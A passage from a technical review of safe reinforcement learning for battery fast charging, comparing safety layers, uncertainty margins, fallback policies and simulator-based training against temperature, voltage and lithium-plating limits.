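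$$I_{\text{hold}}=\sqrt{\frac{T_{\max}-T_{\text{amb}}}{R_{\text{th}}\,R}}.$$

With a ceiling of 45 °C, the cell can be 35 degrees warmer than a 10 °C room but only 9 degrees warmer than a 36 °C room. The holding current, which keeps the cell at the ceiling, is therefore about half as large in the warmer room. If ageing also raises the cell's resistance by 50%, the holding current drops to 41% of its original value. A safety layer that learned on the fresh cell in the cool room would still allow more than twice the current that the old cell can carry in the warm room without exceeding the ceiling.

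A designer could give the layer the room temperature and the SOH as extra inputs. But the warm-up would then have to include hot rooms, cold rooms and cells of every age, which would mean much more unprotected charging.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

In *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols*, Chowdhury, Al-Wahaibi and Lu replace the straight-line prediction with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a standard deviation along with each prediction. It assumes that similar inputs lead to similar results, and a formula called a kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades:

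$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right).$$

For the temperature model, an input $x$ consists of the cell's present temperature, the last current and the next current. The length scale $l$ sets how far apart two inputs can be before one tells the model little about the other. Given past inputs $X$ and the temperatures $y$ that followed them, the prediction for a new input $x^*$ has the mean and variance

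$$\mu=K(x^*,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}y,$$

$$\sigma^2=k(x^*,x^*)-K(x^*,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x^*),$$

where each $K$ is a table of kernel values. Suppose the model has a single exact measurement. At that input the standard deviation is zero. One length scale away, it is already back to 80% of what it was before the measurement.

The layer accepts a current only if

$$\mu+\kappa\sigma\le T_{\max},$$

and otherwise picks the nearest current that passes, as Dalal and colleagues' layer does. A second Gaussian process applies the same rule to voltage. Say the predicted temperature is 44.4 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and $\kappa$ is 3. The upper bound is then $44.4+3\times0.3=45.3$ °C, so the layer reduces the current even though the prediction itself is below 45 °C. At the earlier sensitivity of 0.05 °C per ampere, it has to remove 6 A.

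If the errors are Gaussian, $\kappa=3$ leaves a 0.13% chance of crossing the limit at each step, the same as a margin of three standard deviations left with exploration noise. Coppola and colleagues object that the method relies on the data being Gaussian, which is often hard to verify. If the errors have the same standard deviation but an unknown distribution, the chance could be as high as 10% per step. Chowdhury and colleagues claim only that their charger respects the limits "with a high probability".

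### The price in minutes

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method in PyBaMM, an open-source battery simulator. TD3 agents charged a cell from an SOC of 0.1 to 0.8 in a room at 25 °C. They chose a new current of up to 4.5C every 10 seconds, with limits of 45 °C and 4.3 V. The first five charges used random currents and supplied the data for the Gaussian processes, and correction began with the sixth. From then on, the static version left its Gaussian processes unchanged, while the adaptive version continued to update its predictions.

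| Learner | Final charging time | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 16.83 minutes | In almost all charges |
| TD3 with static model | 18.83 minutes | Only before correction began |
| TD3 with adaptive model | 22 minutes | Only before correction began |

CC-CV charging also stayed within the limits but took much longer than all three. This table includes violations from the first charge onward, so the result is easier to interpret than Trimboli and colleagues' count of zero violations, which excluded the warm-up.

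Plain TD3 was a weak baseline for voltage safety because its reward penalized voltage violations lightly. The reward subtracted 1 point per step, 20 points per degree above the temperature limit and 15 points per volt above the voltage limit. (The printed formula adds the last two terms, which must be a misprint, since the reported scores fall when the cell overheats.) Exceeding the voltage limit by 0.05 V for one step therefore reduced the reward by 0.75 points, less than the 1-point penalty for taking an extra step. Relative to the time penalty, Park and colleagues' voltage penalty was 67 times as large as this one.

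The static version took two minutes (12%) longer than plain TD3. Most of the extra time probably comes from respecting the limits at all, because the margin reduces the current only slightly. With the illustrative 0.3 °C deviation, the cell would settle at 44.1 °C instead of 45 °C, which lowers the current by only 2% under the holding-current formula. In a 36 °C room, the same margin would lower it by 5%.

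The adaptive version took another 3.17 minutes, which is harder to explain. When the room temperature was steady, its predictions were almost identical to the static model's and it used the same standard deviation, so both versions permitted nearly the same currents, but the adaptive version's policy had learned to propose lower ones. That may come from chance differences between the two training runs. Chowdhury and colleagues report one charging time per method, with no spread over repeated runs, so the extra three minutes shouldn't be attributed to the adaptive limit.

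### A warming room and an ageing cell

In the second test, the room stayed at 10 °C for the first 100 charges, then warmed by 0.145 °C per charge until it reached 36 °C. When the warming began, the simulated cell also started to age through SEI growth. The agents chose a current every 15 seconds, and the voltage limit was now 4.4 V, 0.2 V above the limit Park and colleagues used.

The adaptive version keeps the static model as a baseline and learns how far off it is. After each step, it records the residual,

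$$\Delta T_{t+1}=T_{t+1}-\mu_{\text{static}},$$

and trains another Gaussian process to predict the next one. This correction model starts empty at the beginning of each charge and retrains at every step. The layer then requires

$$\mu_{\text{static}}+\mu_{\text{correction}}+\kappa\,\sigma_{\text{static}}\le T_{\max}.$$

Suppose that in a warm room the cell ends each step 0.6 °C hotter than the static model predicts. By the time the cell nears its temperature limit, the correction model has learned to add about 0.6 °C. The upper bound in the earlier example rises from 45.3 °C to 45.9 °C, and the layer has to reduce the current by 18 A instead of 6 A.

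Prediction errors have an advantage over penalties because they are just as informative at 38 °C as at 46 °C. A charger can use them to detect that a cell is heating up faster than expected while the cell is still well within its limits. Park and colleagues' agents, which relied on penalties, had to overheat the altered cell before their scores reflected the change.

The static version broke the temperature limit after about 250 charges, when the room had reached roughly 32 °C. The adaptive version stayed within both limits by reducing the current, which made charging much slower. A CC-CV charge that Chowdhury and colleagues tuned to respect the limits never reached 80%, however long it ran.

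The room warmed and the cell aged at the same time, so the test can't separate the two effects. Temperature probably caused most of the combined effect, since the warmer room alone would halve the holding current, while a couple of hundred charges is a short life for a cell. The result is good evidence that the method can follow a slow change in room temperature, but much weaker evidence that it can follow ageing.

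### Where the protection is missing

Each run began with five charges at random currents between 0.05C and 4.5C, with no protection. Trimboli and colleagues' warm-up needed a hundred or more, so this reduction may be the method's biggest practical improvement. Five charges can still do harm. In the second test they took place at 10 °C, and at that temperature Shen and colleagues' cell began plating at an SOC of 0.213 when charged at 2C. The random currents would often exceed 2C, and neither the temperature limit nor the voltage limit would detect the plating.

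The adaptive version also leaves the first few steps of every later charge uncorrected, because its correction model has no data yet. In the second test, correction started at about the tenth step, and ten steps at 4.5C would add 0.19 to the SOC. Those steps usually won't overheat a cell that starts cool and nearly empty, as it did in the simulations. A car battery that starts half full and hot from a motorway drive is much closer to its limits. The gap seems avoidable, since the static model is available from the first step and a designer could pair it with a wider margin or a low starting current.

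The margin is a deeper problem, because the adaptive version adds the correction to the mean but keeps the static model's standard deviation. The formula for $\sigma^2$ contains the past inputs $X$ but not $y$, the temperatures that followed them, so prediction errors can't change it. For a given input, the standard deviation is the same in a 36 °C room as it was at 10 °C, however wrong the static model's predictions are.

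Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately left the correction model's standard deviation out of the margin. The model has data from only one charge, during which the currents vary little, so its standard deviation is often too large to be useful. But a large standard deviation can also correctly indicate that the model has little relevant data. When conditions are far from those in its data, the correction shrinks towards zero, and the layer relies on the outdated static prediction with an outdated margin. This matters most when the current or temperature changes quickly, and least when the cell has been near its limit for several steps, because the recent data then come from similar conditions.

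A model can instead give measurements less weight as they age. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) includes time in the kernel, so that two measurements count as less similar the further apart they are in time. Suppose the time part of the kernel has the same bell shape as before, with a length scale of 100 charges. For an input measured once, without noise, the standard deviation rises back to 47% of its value before the measurement after 50 charges and to 80% after 100. The margin therefore widens unless new data arrive, and no one has to detect that conditions have changed.

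Their method tracked a moving safe region in a realistic case study with gas compressors. It searches for good operating settings, so it would need adapting to choose a whole sequence of charging currents. A car unused for three months would probably have to return to slow charging until it had fresh measurements, which seems reasonable if the season has changed.

### Why the protected agents learned more slowly

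Both protected agents took longer to train than plain TD3. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the currents used to train the critic and those used to train the actor.

Suppose the agent proposes 30 A for a hot cell and the layer applies 16 A. The algorithm stores the 16 A with the reward and the next state, so the critic learns about currents up to 16 A in that state. But the actor's update uses the critic's slope at 30 A, where the critic has no data. If more current was better up to 16 A, the critic may well extrapolate that 31 A is better than 30 A.

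Chowdhury and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by also using the uncorrected next current in the critic's target. They call this partially effective. It isn't obvious that this should help, since the target then depends on the critic's values for currents the cell never received.

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this mismatch can reduce rewards. The researchers trained TD3 on simulated robots whose actions had to stay within limits. In one version, the critic learned from corrected actions while the actor's update used proposed ones, and in the other, both used proposed actions and the correction was treated as part of the robot's environment. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

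| Robot and limit | Critic learns from corrected actions | Critic learns from proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, total torque | −4.65 | 17.81 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 6,062 | 8,255 |
| Hopper, power and torque | 987 | 3,179 |
| Hopper, power only | 3,151 | 3,354 |

The loss in performance ranged from almost nothing to complete failure at the task. These robots have two to six actions and a charger has only one, so the size of the effect may be different for a charger.

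*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, training the critic on the actions the system actually executed. It argues that because 16 A produced the next temperature, storing 30 A would attribute the result to the wrong cause. That is correct if the critic is meant to value physical currents. If it is meant to value proposals, storing 30 A is also correct, because proposing 30 A led to that temperature through the layer. Either choice works as long as the actor's update follows it too, but Chowdhury and colleagues' algorithm mixes the two.

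Even with a consistent algorithm, all proposals that the layer cuts to the same current receive the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. They cite earlier work in which agents trained with this penalty often outperformed agents trained with a constant penalty or none, and a later study that confirmed this on real quadrotor drones.

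Chowdhury and colleagues' reward has no such term and penalises only actual violations, which the layer prevents. The policy in their static version ended up proposing close to the maximum current for about 100 of the roughly 113 steps in a charge, and the layer began reducing that current after 20 steps. The finished charger therefore behaved much like the selector rule (apply the largest current that every limit allows), with Gaussian processes supplying the limits. This is often close to optimal for fast charging, but it leaves unclear what the reinforcement learning contributed. It also means the policy was unlikely to be cautious on its own when the layer's predictions went wrong in the warm room.

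### Limits that follow the cell's age

Chowdhury and colleagues adapt the prediction but leave the limits unchanged. A voltage that is safe for a fresh cell may cause plating in an old one, so the limits may need to change too.

Yuan and Zou (2025), in *Lifelong reinforcement learning for health-aware fast charging of lithium-ion batteries*, worked out such a limit in simulation. They charged a cell repeatedly until its SOH fell to 0.8, using a controller that could read the anode overpotential and kept it at a small positive value. Each time the cell reached an SOC of 0.8, they recorded the highest terminal voltage of that charge. The resulting curve gives a cut-off voltage for each SOH, which a TD3 charger can use without measuring the anode.

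The whole curve lies between about 4.13 and 4.18 V, so a fixed limit of 4.2 V would be too high at every age. The limits of 4.3 and 4.4 V in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests would be even further above it, though the right value depends on the cell. In the follow-up study, Yuan and colleagues used a voltage penalty that changes with SOH and measured up to 21.4% more equivalent full cycles than with CC-CV, at a similar charging speed. Both results come from simulated cells. The curve also takes only SOH into account, but plating depends heavily on temperature, so cold weather could make the cut-off unsafe at any age.

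*Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* describes its charger as adaptive, but the language model always receives a placeholder SOH of 1, and the safety filter's limits never change. In one simulated 5 Ah cell, the agent charged at about 7.5 A for most of the charge, which is the filter's cap of 1.5C for a new cell. When the agent was compared with CC-CV, that cell had only 46% of its capacity left, so the same current would be 3.3C relative to its remaining capacity. The agent still preserved more capacity than 1C CC-CV, which left 28% after the same charging energy. However, each figure comes from a single run, and some of the simulated cells fell to an SOH of 80% within six cycles, far faster than a usable car battery would.

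Coppola and colleagues cover the range of ages in advance, so their agents do not need to adapt. They trained agents on simulated cells with an SOH from 85% to 100% and small random differences in manufacture and cooling. The charger had to reach 90% within 80 minutes without exceeding 4.2 V or 45 °C. When a single agent failed their check, they divided the starting conditions into eight regions by voltage and temperature and trained a separate agent for each. The first measurement of a charge determines which agent is used.

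To test the result, they simulated 100,000 charges and grouped them into short sequences of events, none of which could lead to a failure. From this they concluded with 99.9999% confidence that at least 99.956% of new charges from the same distribution will succeed. The guarantee doesn't assume a bell curve, so it is firmer than a margin of three standard deviations. In some regions the charger was also up to 20 minutes faster than CC-CV at 3.5 A, with about the same capacity loss.

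The guarantee applies only within the tested range, which does not include a cell at 80% SOH or one that starts a charge at 5 °C. The ageing model includes SEI growth but not lithium plating. Even within the tested range, a guaranteed success rate of 99.956% allows as many as 1.6 failures per car, on average, over ten years of daily charging, although a failure may only mean that the charge took longer than 80 minutes.

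## Can a charger be safe from its very first action?

A safety layer needs measurements taken close to a cell's limits before it can keep the cell below them. The chargers with a warm-up gather those measurements by applying random currents without protection. Kandel and Moura (2020) call this a "chicken and egg" problem in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*.

Only prior knowledge can break this regress. Vignola, Lee and colleagues point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that nobody can certify even one policy as safe without making some assumptions about the system.

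A battery designer always knows something about how to charge the cell safely before learning starts. The designer may know a single safe action, such as charging at a very low current for one second, but that covers only one step. A cautious policy, such as CC-CV at a small fraction of the rate the manufacturer allows, covers the whole charge but makes it slow. The designer may also know a bound on the cell's behaviour, for example that one more ampere never adds more than 0.1 °C to the temperature after a step. The charger can use a bound to check whether untried currents are safe, but the bound has to hold for every state the cell can reach.

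### Learning from one safe current

Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, built a charger that starts with one known safe current and a neural network with random weights. In the first second, it applies the safe current and records what the cell does. In every later second, it refits the network to all the measurements so far and uses the network's prediction errors to work out how far below the limit to stay. It then uses the network to plan the next few currents and applies only the first before planning again. This kind of planning is called model predictive control.

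The plan has to satisfy a tightened limit,

$$V_{\text{predicted}}+r\le V_{\max},$$

where $r$ is the offset. Suppose the limit is 4.2 V. With an early offset of 0.10 V, the planned voltage may not exceed 4.10 V. Once the predictions have improved and the offset has shrunk to 0.01 V, the plan can go up to 4.19 V. In the 0.060-ohm model, the first offset costs about 1.7 A of charging current and the second about 0.2 A.

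The offset has to cover more than the errors already seen, because a short record may have missed the worst ones. Kandel and Moura therefore consider every error distribution close to the recorded one. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counted as the amount of sand times how far it moves. All distributions within a distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded one, $\hat P$, form a Wasserstein ball, and the limit has to hold for the worst of them:

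$$\inf_{P:\,W(P,\hat P)\le\epsilon} P\big[V_{\text{predicted}}+R\le V_{\max}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\eta.$$

Here $R$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is the risk that the designer accepts.

For one limit and one step, the answer has a simple form. The cheapest way to make violations more likely is to take the largest errors and make them larger still. Moving a share $\eta$ of the probability by a distance $x$ costs $\eta x$, so a budget of $\epsilon$ moves it by $\epsilon/\eta$. The offset is then roughly

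$$r\approx(\text{average of the largest share } \eta \text{ of errors})+\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}.$$

If $\eta=0.025$, the largest errors average 0.02 V and $\epsilon$ is 0.002 V, the offset is $0.02+0.002/0.025=0.02+0.08=0.10$ V. The 0.08 V term, four fifths of the margin, guards against errors that nobody has observed. If the average error and $\epsilon$ both fall to a tenth of these values, the offset falls to 0.01 V.

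The radius of the ball depends on the number of recorded errors, $\ell$:

$$\epsilon=C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\ell}\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}}.$$

$C$ reflects how widely the errors scatter, and $\beta$ is the desired confidence that the ball contains the true distribution. Quadrupling the number of measurements halves the radius. Unlike a margin of three standard deviations, this calculation doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

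Errors also build up when the network predicts several steps ahead, since each prediction starts from the one before. The charger therefore plans only one second ahead at first and reaches its full horizon of eight seconds after a little under a minute. It records errors separately for each number of steps ahead.

### Ten simulated charges

Kandel and Moura tested the method on a circuit model of a lithium-iron-phosphate cell with a capacity of about 2.3 Ah. The charger had 500 seconds to raise the SOC from 0.2 to 0.8, with currents up to 40 A and a voltage limit of 3.6 V. The baseline was the same controller without the offset. They ran each version ten times from different random weights and counted violations from the first second.

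| | With offset | Without offset |
|---|---|---|
| Time above 3.6 V, average | 0.68% | 12.22% |
| Time above 3.6 V, range over runs | 0–4.0% | 4.4–27.8% |
| Runs with no violation | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Peak voltage, average | 3.648 V | 3.691 V |
| Peak voltage, worst run | 3.769 V | 3.768 V |
| Charging time, average | 7.36 minutes | 7.05 minutes |

The offset reduced the time above the limit from about 61 seconds per charge to 3.4 seconds. This is a large improvement for a controller that begins with no model, and the count does not leave out any unprotected warm-up. The average also stayed below the accepted risk of 2.5%, although one run was at 4.0%.

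The offset did much less to reduce the worst violation. The highest peak was about 0.17 V above the limit both with and without it. Another protected run exceeded the limit for only one second but reached 3.749 V.

A likely reason is that the charger measures its errors on the same data it used to fit the network. A network with ten hidden neurons can match the first few measurements almost exactly, so the recorded errors may be smallest when the model is least reliable. The ball is widest at that point, but the offset also scales with the spread of the recorded errors, so it stays small when those errors are close to zero. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it needs past errors to resemble the next one, and they may not when the charger first tries a much higher current.

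The offset slows charging only modestly. One baseline run never reached an SOC of 0.8, and the baseline average seems to include it as the full 500 seconds. Without that run, the baseline averages 6.9 minutes, so the offset adds about 28 seconds, or 7%. However, a baseline with no margin is easy to beat. Comparing the offset with a fixed margin of 0.05 V would have better tested whether the Wasserstein calculation is worth its complexity.

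Kandel and Moura assume that any current up to 25 A (about 11C for this cell) is safe in the first second. Through the circuit's 0.01-ohm series resistance, 25 A immediately raises the voltage by 0.25 V. In an old cell with twice the resistance, the voltage would jump by 0.5 V, so the assumption already relies on considerable knowledge of the cell. A designer could start at 1 A instead and lose almost no charging progress, since even 25 A adds only 0.3% to the SOC in one second.

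The method also requires that some sequence of currents reach the target within the limits, and that the quantity being limited change smoothly with the state and the current. Under what Kandel and Moura call the tightrope assumption, there must be many such sequences. If there were only one, any deviation would fail, as on a tightrope, and the agent couldn't try anything new. A stricter version requires that, for each random disturbance the agent might add to its currents, some plan stay within the limits both with and without that disturbance. Kandel and Moura admit that this is difficult to verify for a particular problem.

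Battery charging probably meets the condition for voltage, because a charger that plans 2 A below the limit can absorb an extra 2 A. A tight deadline could remove that margin, and so could a large offset on a nearly full cell. If the cell rests at 4.12 V and the tightened limit is 4.10 V, even zero current violates the limit. In such cases, Kandel and Moura let the controller reduce the offset to the largest usable value or return to a known safe input.

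### The same idea in Q-learning

Kandel and Moura's deep Q-learning version does without a model of the cell. Next to the usual $Q$, the agent trains a second function, $D(s,a)$, which estimates the total future violation if it applies current $a$ now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$D(s,a)=c(s,a)+\min_{a'}D(s',a').$$

The agent may choose only currents for which $D$ is not above zero. The cost $c$ starts to count at a limit shifted inwards by an offset $q$:

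$$c=\max\{0,\;V-(3.6-q)\}.$$

With $q=0.1$ V, a voltage of 3.55 V incurs a penalty of 0.05 even though the cell is still within its real limit. The agent can therefore learn from harmless violations.

In the simpler of two simulated studies, Kandel and Moura trained ten agents for 25 charges each, again under a 3.6 V limit. The first charge had no protection, because the offset needs errors from at least one round of fitting. Of the 240 later charges, 3 (1.25%) crossed the limit. If all ten first charges also crossed it, the total would be 13 of 250 (5.2%).

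Plain deep Q-learning violated the limit regularly, and in six of the ten runs it ended up applying no current. Its reward may explain why it stopped charging. At an SOC of 0.2, with a target of 0.7, the penalty for each step is $(0.7-0.2)^2=0.25$. With the listed discount factor of 0.5, the total penalty for never charging is 0.5, half the penalty for one violation.

The guarantee is weaker here than in the version with a model. The offset comes from the temporal-difference error, the gap between $D(s,a)$ and the target that the next step provides. This error measures only how well the estimates agree with one another, so it can be zero even when they are wrong about the cell. If the first charge never reaches even the shifted limit, an estimate of $D=0$ for every current fits all the data perfectly. The errors and the offset are then zero, and the agent may choose any current. Kandel and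 Moura acknowledge that, for this reason, their theoretical guarantees don't carry over exactly.

They also state that the method can't handle a system that changes over time. As a cell ages, old measurements would contradict new ones and the offset would grow. The charger would probably be overly cautious rather than unsafe, but it would charge more and more slowly unless it stopped relying on old data.

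Their second study used an electrochemical model of an NMC cell with limits on temperature and on the concentrations of lithium inside the cell. With an accepted risk of 5%, 4.82% of steps broke some limit, or about 67 seconds in a charge of 1,400 seconds. The protected agents broke the temperature limit more than the plain ones did. Kandel and Moura explain that this limit becomes relevant only after a period of high current, and their agents learned to charge harder.

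### When a safe step leads to an unsafe state

The 25 A starting current also shows why one safe step isn't enough. In Kandel and Moura's circuit, 25 A raises the voltage 0.26 V above its resting value after one second and 0.50 V after a minute. A cell resting at 3.25 V would go from 3.51 V, which is within the limit, to 3.75 V, which is over it, even if we ignore the rise in its resting voltage. Cutting the current fixes the excess voltage immediately, but by the time a charger detects a temperature problem, it may be too late to keep the temperature within its limit.

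Yang and colleagues make the missing requirement precise with what they call a feasible zone. This is a set $Z$ of pairs, each made up of a state $x$ and an action $u$, with two properties. Every state in the zone is within the limits, and every action in the zone leads back into it:

$$\hat f(x,u)\subseteq \text{states of } Z\quad\text{for every }(x,u)\in Z.$$

Here $\hat f(x,u)$ is the set of all next states that the designer still considers possible. For a charger, the pair "44 °C, 2C" belongs to the zone only if every temperature that might follow is within the limit and can be paired with at least one current to form another pair in the zone. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition required that the agent be able to return to where it started, but this one requires only that it always have a safe next action.

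Yang and colleagues don't let the agent avoid danger by stopping a run before the task is finished. This makes sense for a car heading towards a wall, because switching off the controller won't prevent the crash. In Kandel and Moura's second test, a simulated car learned to avoid obstacles. Its known safe action was zero acceleration and zero steering, which leaves a moving car rolling straight on. A battery charger seems to have a better safe action, because zero current stops the charge.

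### How far zero current works

In Kandel and Moura's electrochemical study, the plain agents often chose the maximum current, which used up the dissolved lithium near the anode and crashed the simulation. An emergency rule that cut the current to zero when the concentration fell too low kept the simulation running. Whether the same rule would protect a real cell depends on the limit. Basic physics gives a rough answer, though it is inferred rather than measured.

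Zero current is an excellent fallback for limiting voltage. When the current stops, the excess voltage caused by resistance disappears at once, and any other voltage above the resting level fades. This fallback fails only if the cell is already so full that its resting voltage is above the limit. Zero current should also stop new lithium plating, since reducing the current to 1C was enough to do so in Shen and colleagues' test.

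Temperature is less obedient. Let $T_c$ be the core temperature and $T_s$ the surface temperature. With no current, the surface warms or cools according to

$$C_s\frac{dT_s}{dt}=\frac{T_c-T_s}{R_c}-\frac{T_s-T_{\text{amb}}}{R_u},$$

where $C_s$ is the heat capacity of the surface layer, $R_c$ the resistance to heat flowing from core to surface, and $R_u$ the resistance to heat flowing from the surface to the room. Suppose $R_u$ is twice $R_c$ and the surface has just reached a 45 °C ceiling. In a 25 °C room, zero current stops the surface from getting any hotter only if the core is at most 10 degrees hotter than the surface. In a 36 °C room, the difference can be at most 4.5 degrees. If the core is 8 degrees hotter, the same fallback works in the first room and fails in the second. The charger would have to cut the current earlier in the warm room, and it can't measure the core temperature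 that determines how much earlier.

Self-heating is a more serious exception because the heat comes from chemical reactions, which continue without current. A cell at 55 °C that cools towards a 25 °C room with a time constant of 20 minutes loses about 1.5 °C per minute. Self-heating first becomes measurable at 0.02 °C per minute, far below that rate, so cutting the current still works. At 150 °C, the same cell would lose about 6 °C per minute, less than half of the 15 °C per minute that marks the start of runaway. Cutting the current can therefore prevent runaway but probably can't stop it once it has started. A cell surrounded by hot neighbours loses heat more slowly and would reach that point sooner.

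Many simulators can't reproduce this failure. In Kandel and Moura's thermal model, all the heat comes from the charging current, so a hot cell always cools at zero current. An agent trained in that model would never see the fallback fail.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) criticises an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can effectively "stop time" in any state. Cutting a charger's current to zero doesn't quite do that, because heat keeps moving after charging stops. It also leaves the driver with an uncharged car, so a fallback that keeps charging slowly would be more useful.

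### Falling back on a cautious policy

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues published a method of this kind called SOOPER. It needs a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or from recorded data. They assume this policy stays within a cost budget $d$ in every version of the system that the designer considers possible.

Before each action, the algorithm asks what would happen if the agent took it and then handed control to the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come:

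$$\Phi=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The agent's action goes ahead only if $\Phi<d$; otherwise, the cautious policy acts. Suppose a charger has a budget of one degree of excess temperature for one step and has already used 0.3 of it. If we ignore the discount, a current with an estimated future cost of 0.5 is acceptable, while one with an estimated cost of 0.8 would trigger the cautious policy. The check covers the rest of the charge, so it accounts for delayed heating if the learned model does.

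The estimate $Q_c$ includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, so the cautious policy takes over often at first and less often as measurements accumulate. The agent practices riskier actions inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives only the reward that the cautious policy is expected to earn from that point on. This encourages the agent to look for actions that are better than the cautious policy's and don't trigger a takeover.

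Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability every training episode meets the budget, and that performance approaches the best possible. They assume, among other things, smooth dynamics with known bounds and normally distributed noise. But the budget limits the *expected* cost, and they leave limits on individual states to future work.

A battery designer can't close this gap by setting the budget to zero. $\Phi$ is a sum of costs, so it could never fall below $d$, and the cautious policy would stay in control forever. The designer could instead start counting cost at 43 °C and allow a small budget, which would make it unlikely, though still possible, that the cell exceeds 45 °C.

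The evidence from hardware is encouraging. Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 decisions per second and delays in steering and measurement. They started with a cautious policy from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost budget throughout training and ended up earning about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

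### Checking many possible systems at once

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wendl's, proposed another way of handling uncertainty. Their method, SBSRL, draws a set of possible systems and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

Each $f^m$ is one possible version of the system, and $\Delta$ is a small margin for the difference between the real system and the closest version in the set. A charger might simulate the same policy on several hundred cells with different resistances and cooling, and reject it if any cell gets too hot. As real data come in, the algorithm adjusts the versions to fit.

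The guarantee requires at least one version to be close to the real system. If each randomly drawn version has a 1% chance of being close, 299 versions give a 95% chance that at least one is. If the chance is 0.01%, reaching the same 95% takes about 30,000 versions. Vignola and colleagues say far fewer are enough in practice, but the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

SBSRL also requires each episode to provide a minimum amount of new information. Many other methods add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, and the designer has to choose its size. In SBSRL, if the most rewarding policy already provides enough information, the agent follows that policy. Exploration ends when no safe policy would provide enough. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one the agent could have reached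 safely.

In simulated pendulum and pole-balancing tasks, SBSRL kept the cost within budget in every episode, while a version that checked only the average predicted system did not. In three runs on a race car, starting from recorded drives, SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within budget. The hardware version used a group of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the proof. The cost in the car test was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a light bump could still count as safe.

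### Expanding a zone without any violations

SEE, Yang and colleagues' method from February 2026, comes closest to the strict meaning of safe exploration because it allows no violation in any state. The agent starts with a small feasible zone and takes measurements inside it. These measurements rule out some possible outcomes of actions outside the zone, so the zone can grow. Exploration ends at an equilibrium, when the measurements can't enlarge the zone any further and there are no new ones to take inside it.

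The agent can learn about untried actions because the method assumes a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly outcomes can change as the action changes. With the earlier bound of 0.1 °C per ampere, if 10 A warmed a cell by 0.5 °C in one step, 14 A can warm it by at most 0.9 °C. A cell at 44 °C would stay below a 45 °C limit, so the charger can try 14 A as long as the resulting state also has a safe continuation. If 14 A turns out to add only 0.6 °C, the bound permits up to 18 A.

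Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks during this process. They tested the method on three simulated control tasks and report no violations. The final zone covered all of the largest possible zone in a simple motion task, 52% in a pendulum task and 96% in a steering task.

These results depend heavily on what the agent knew beforehand. In the motion task, the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the agent still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it found only about 1%. An estimate below the true value would remove the guarantee. The agent also knew exactly how the system behaved near its resting point, and without that knowledge it found 0.04% of the zone. In the steering task, the agent managed without this knowledge.

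This sensitivity would be a problem for a battery. If resistance rises by 50% over a cell's life, so does the heat produced at a given current, and a bound that is safe for the old cell is much too loose for the new one. The calculation must also cover every combination of state and action, and its computing time grows with the cube of their number. A grid of 50 SOC values, 50 temperatures and 20 currents has 50,000 combinations, whose cube is about $10^{14}$, before counting the possible outcomes of each. Yang and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger problems but haven't tested them.

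None of the main experiments in these three papers involves a battery, and SEE has no hardware test. Charging suits the methods in some respects, because it has few actions and divides naturally into episodes. But all three treat the system as unchanging, while a cell ages with every charge. Their safety during training also depends on a starting point that someone has to provide. For the race cars, this came from a simulator in one study and from recorded drives in the other.

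## Can the exploring be done in a simulator or on test cells instead?

Most designers avoid the problem of safe exploration by letting the agent exceed its limits on simulated cells. They then turn off the exploration noise and install only the finished policy in a real charger. The policy's safety therefore depends on how accurate the simulator was, especially near the limits, where a fast charger spends much of its time.

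### What the simulator has to get right

Simulator errors in voltage or surface temperature are easier to handle than errors in plating. If a real cell has a resistance of 0.070 ohms and the simulated one had 0.060, the real cell's voltage at 9 A will be 0.09 V higher than in training. The BMS measures that voltage, so the policy can respond and the BMS can cut the current. But an error in the plating model may go unnoticed for months, because a charger can't measure the anode overpotential of a commercial cell.

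Researchers also have little data to fit a plating model to. Yuan and colleagues simulated an LG M50, a commercial 5 Ah cell. Researchers had previously compared the cell's electrochemical model with experimental discharge curves at several currents, but plating happens during charging. Yuan and colleagues took the ageing parameters from a published model, which they say doesn't independently validate the lifetimes they report.

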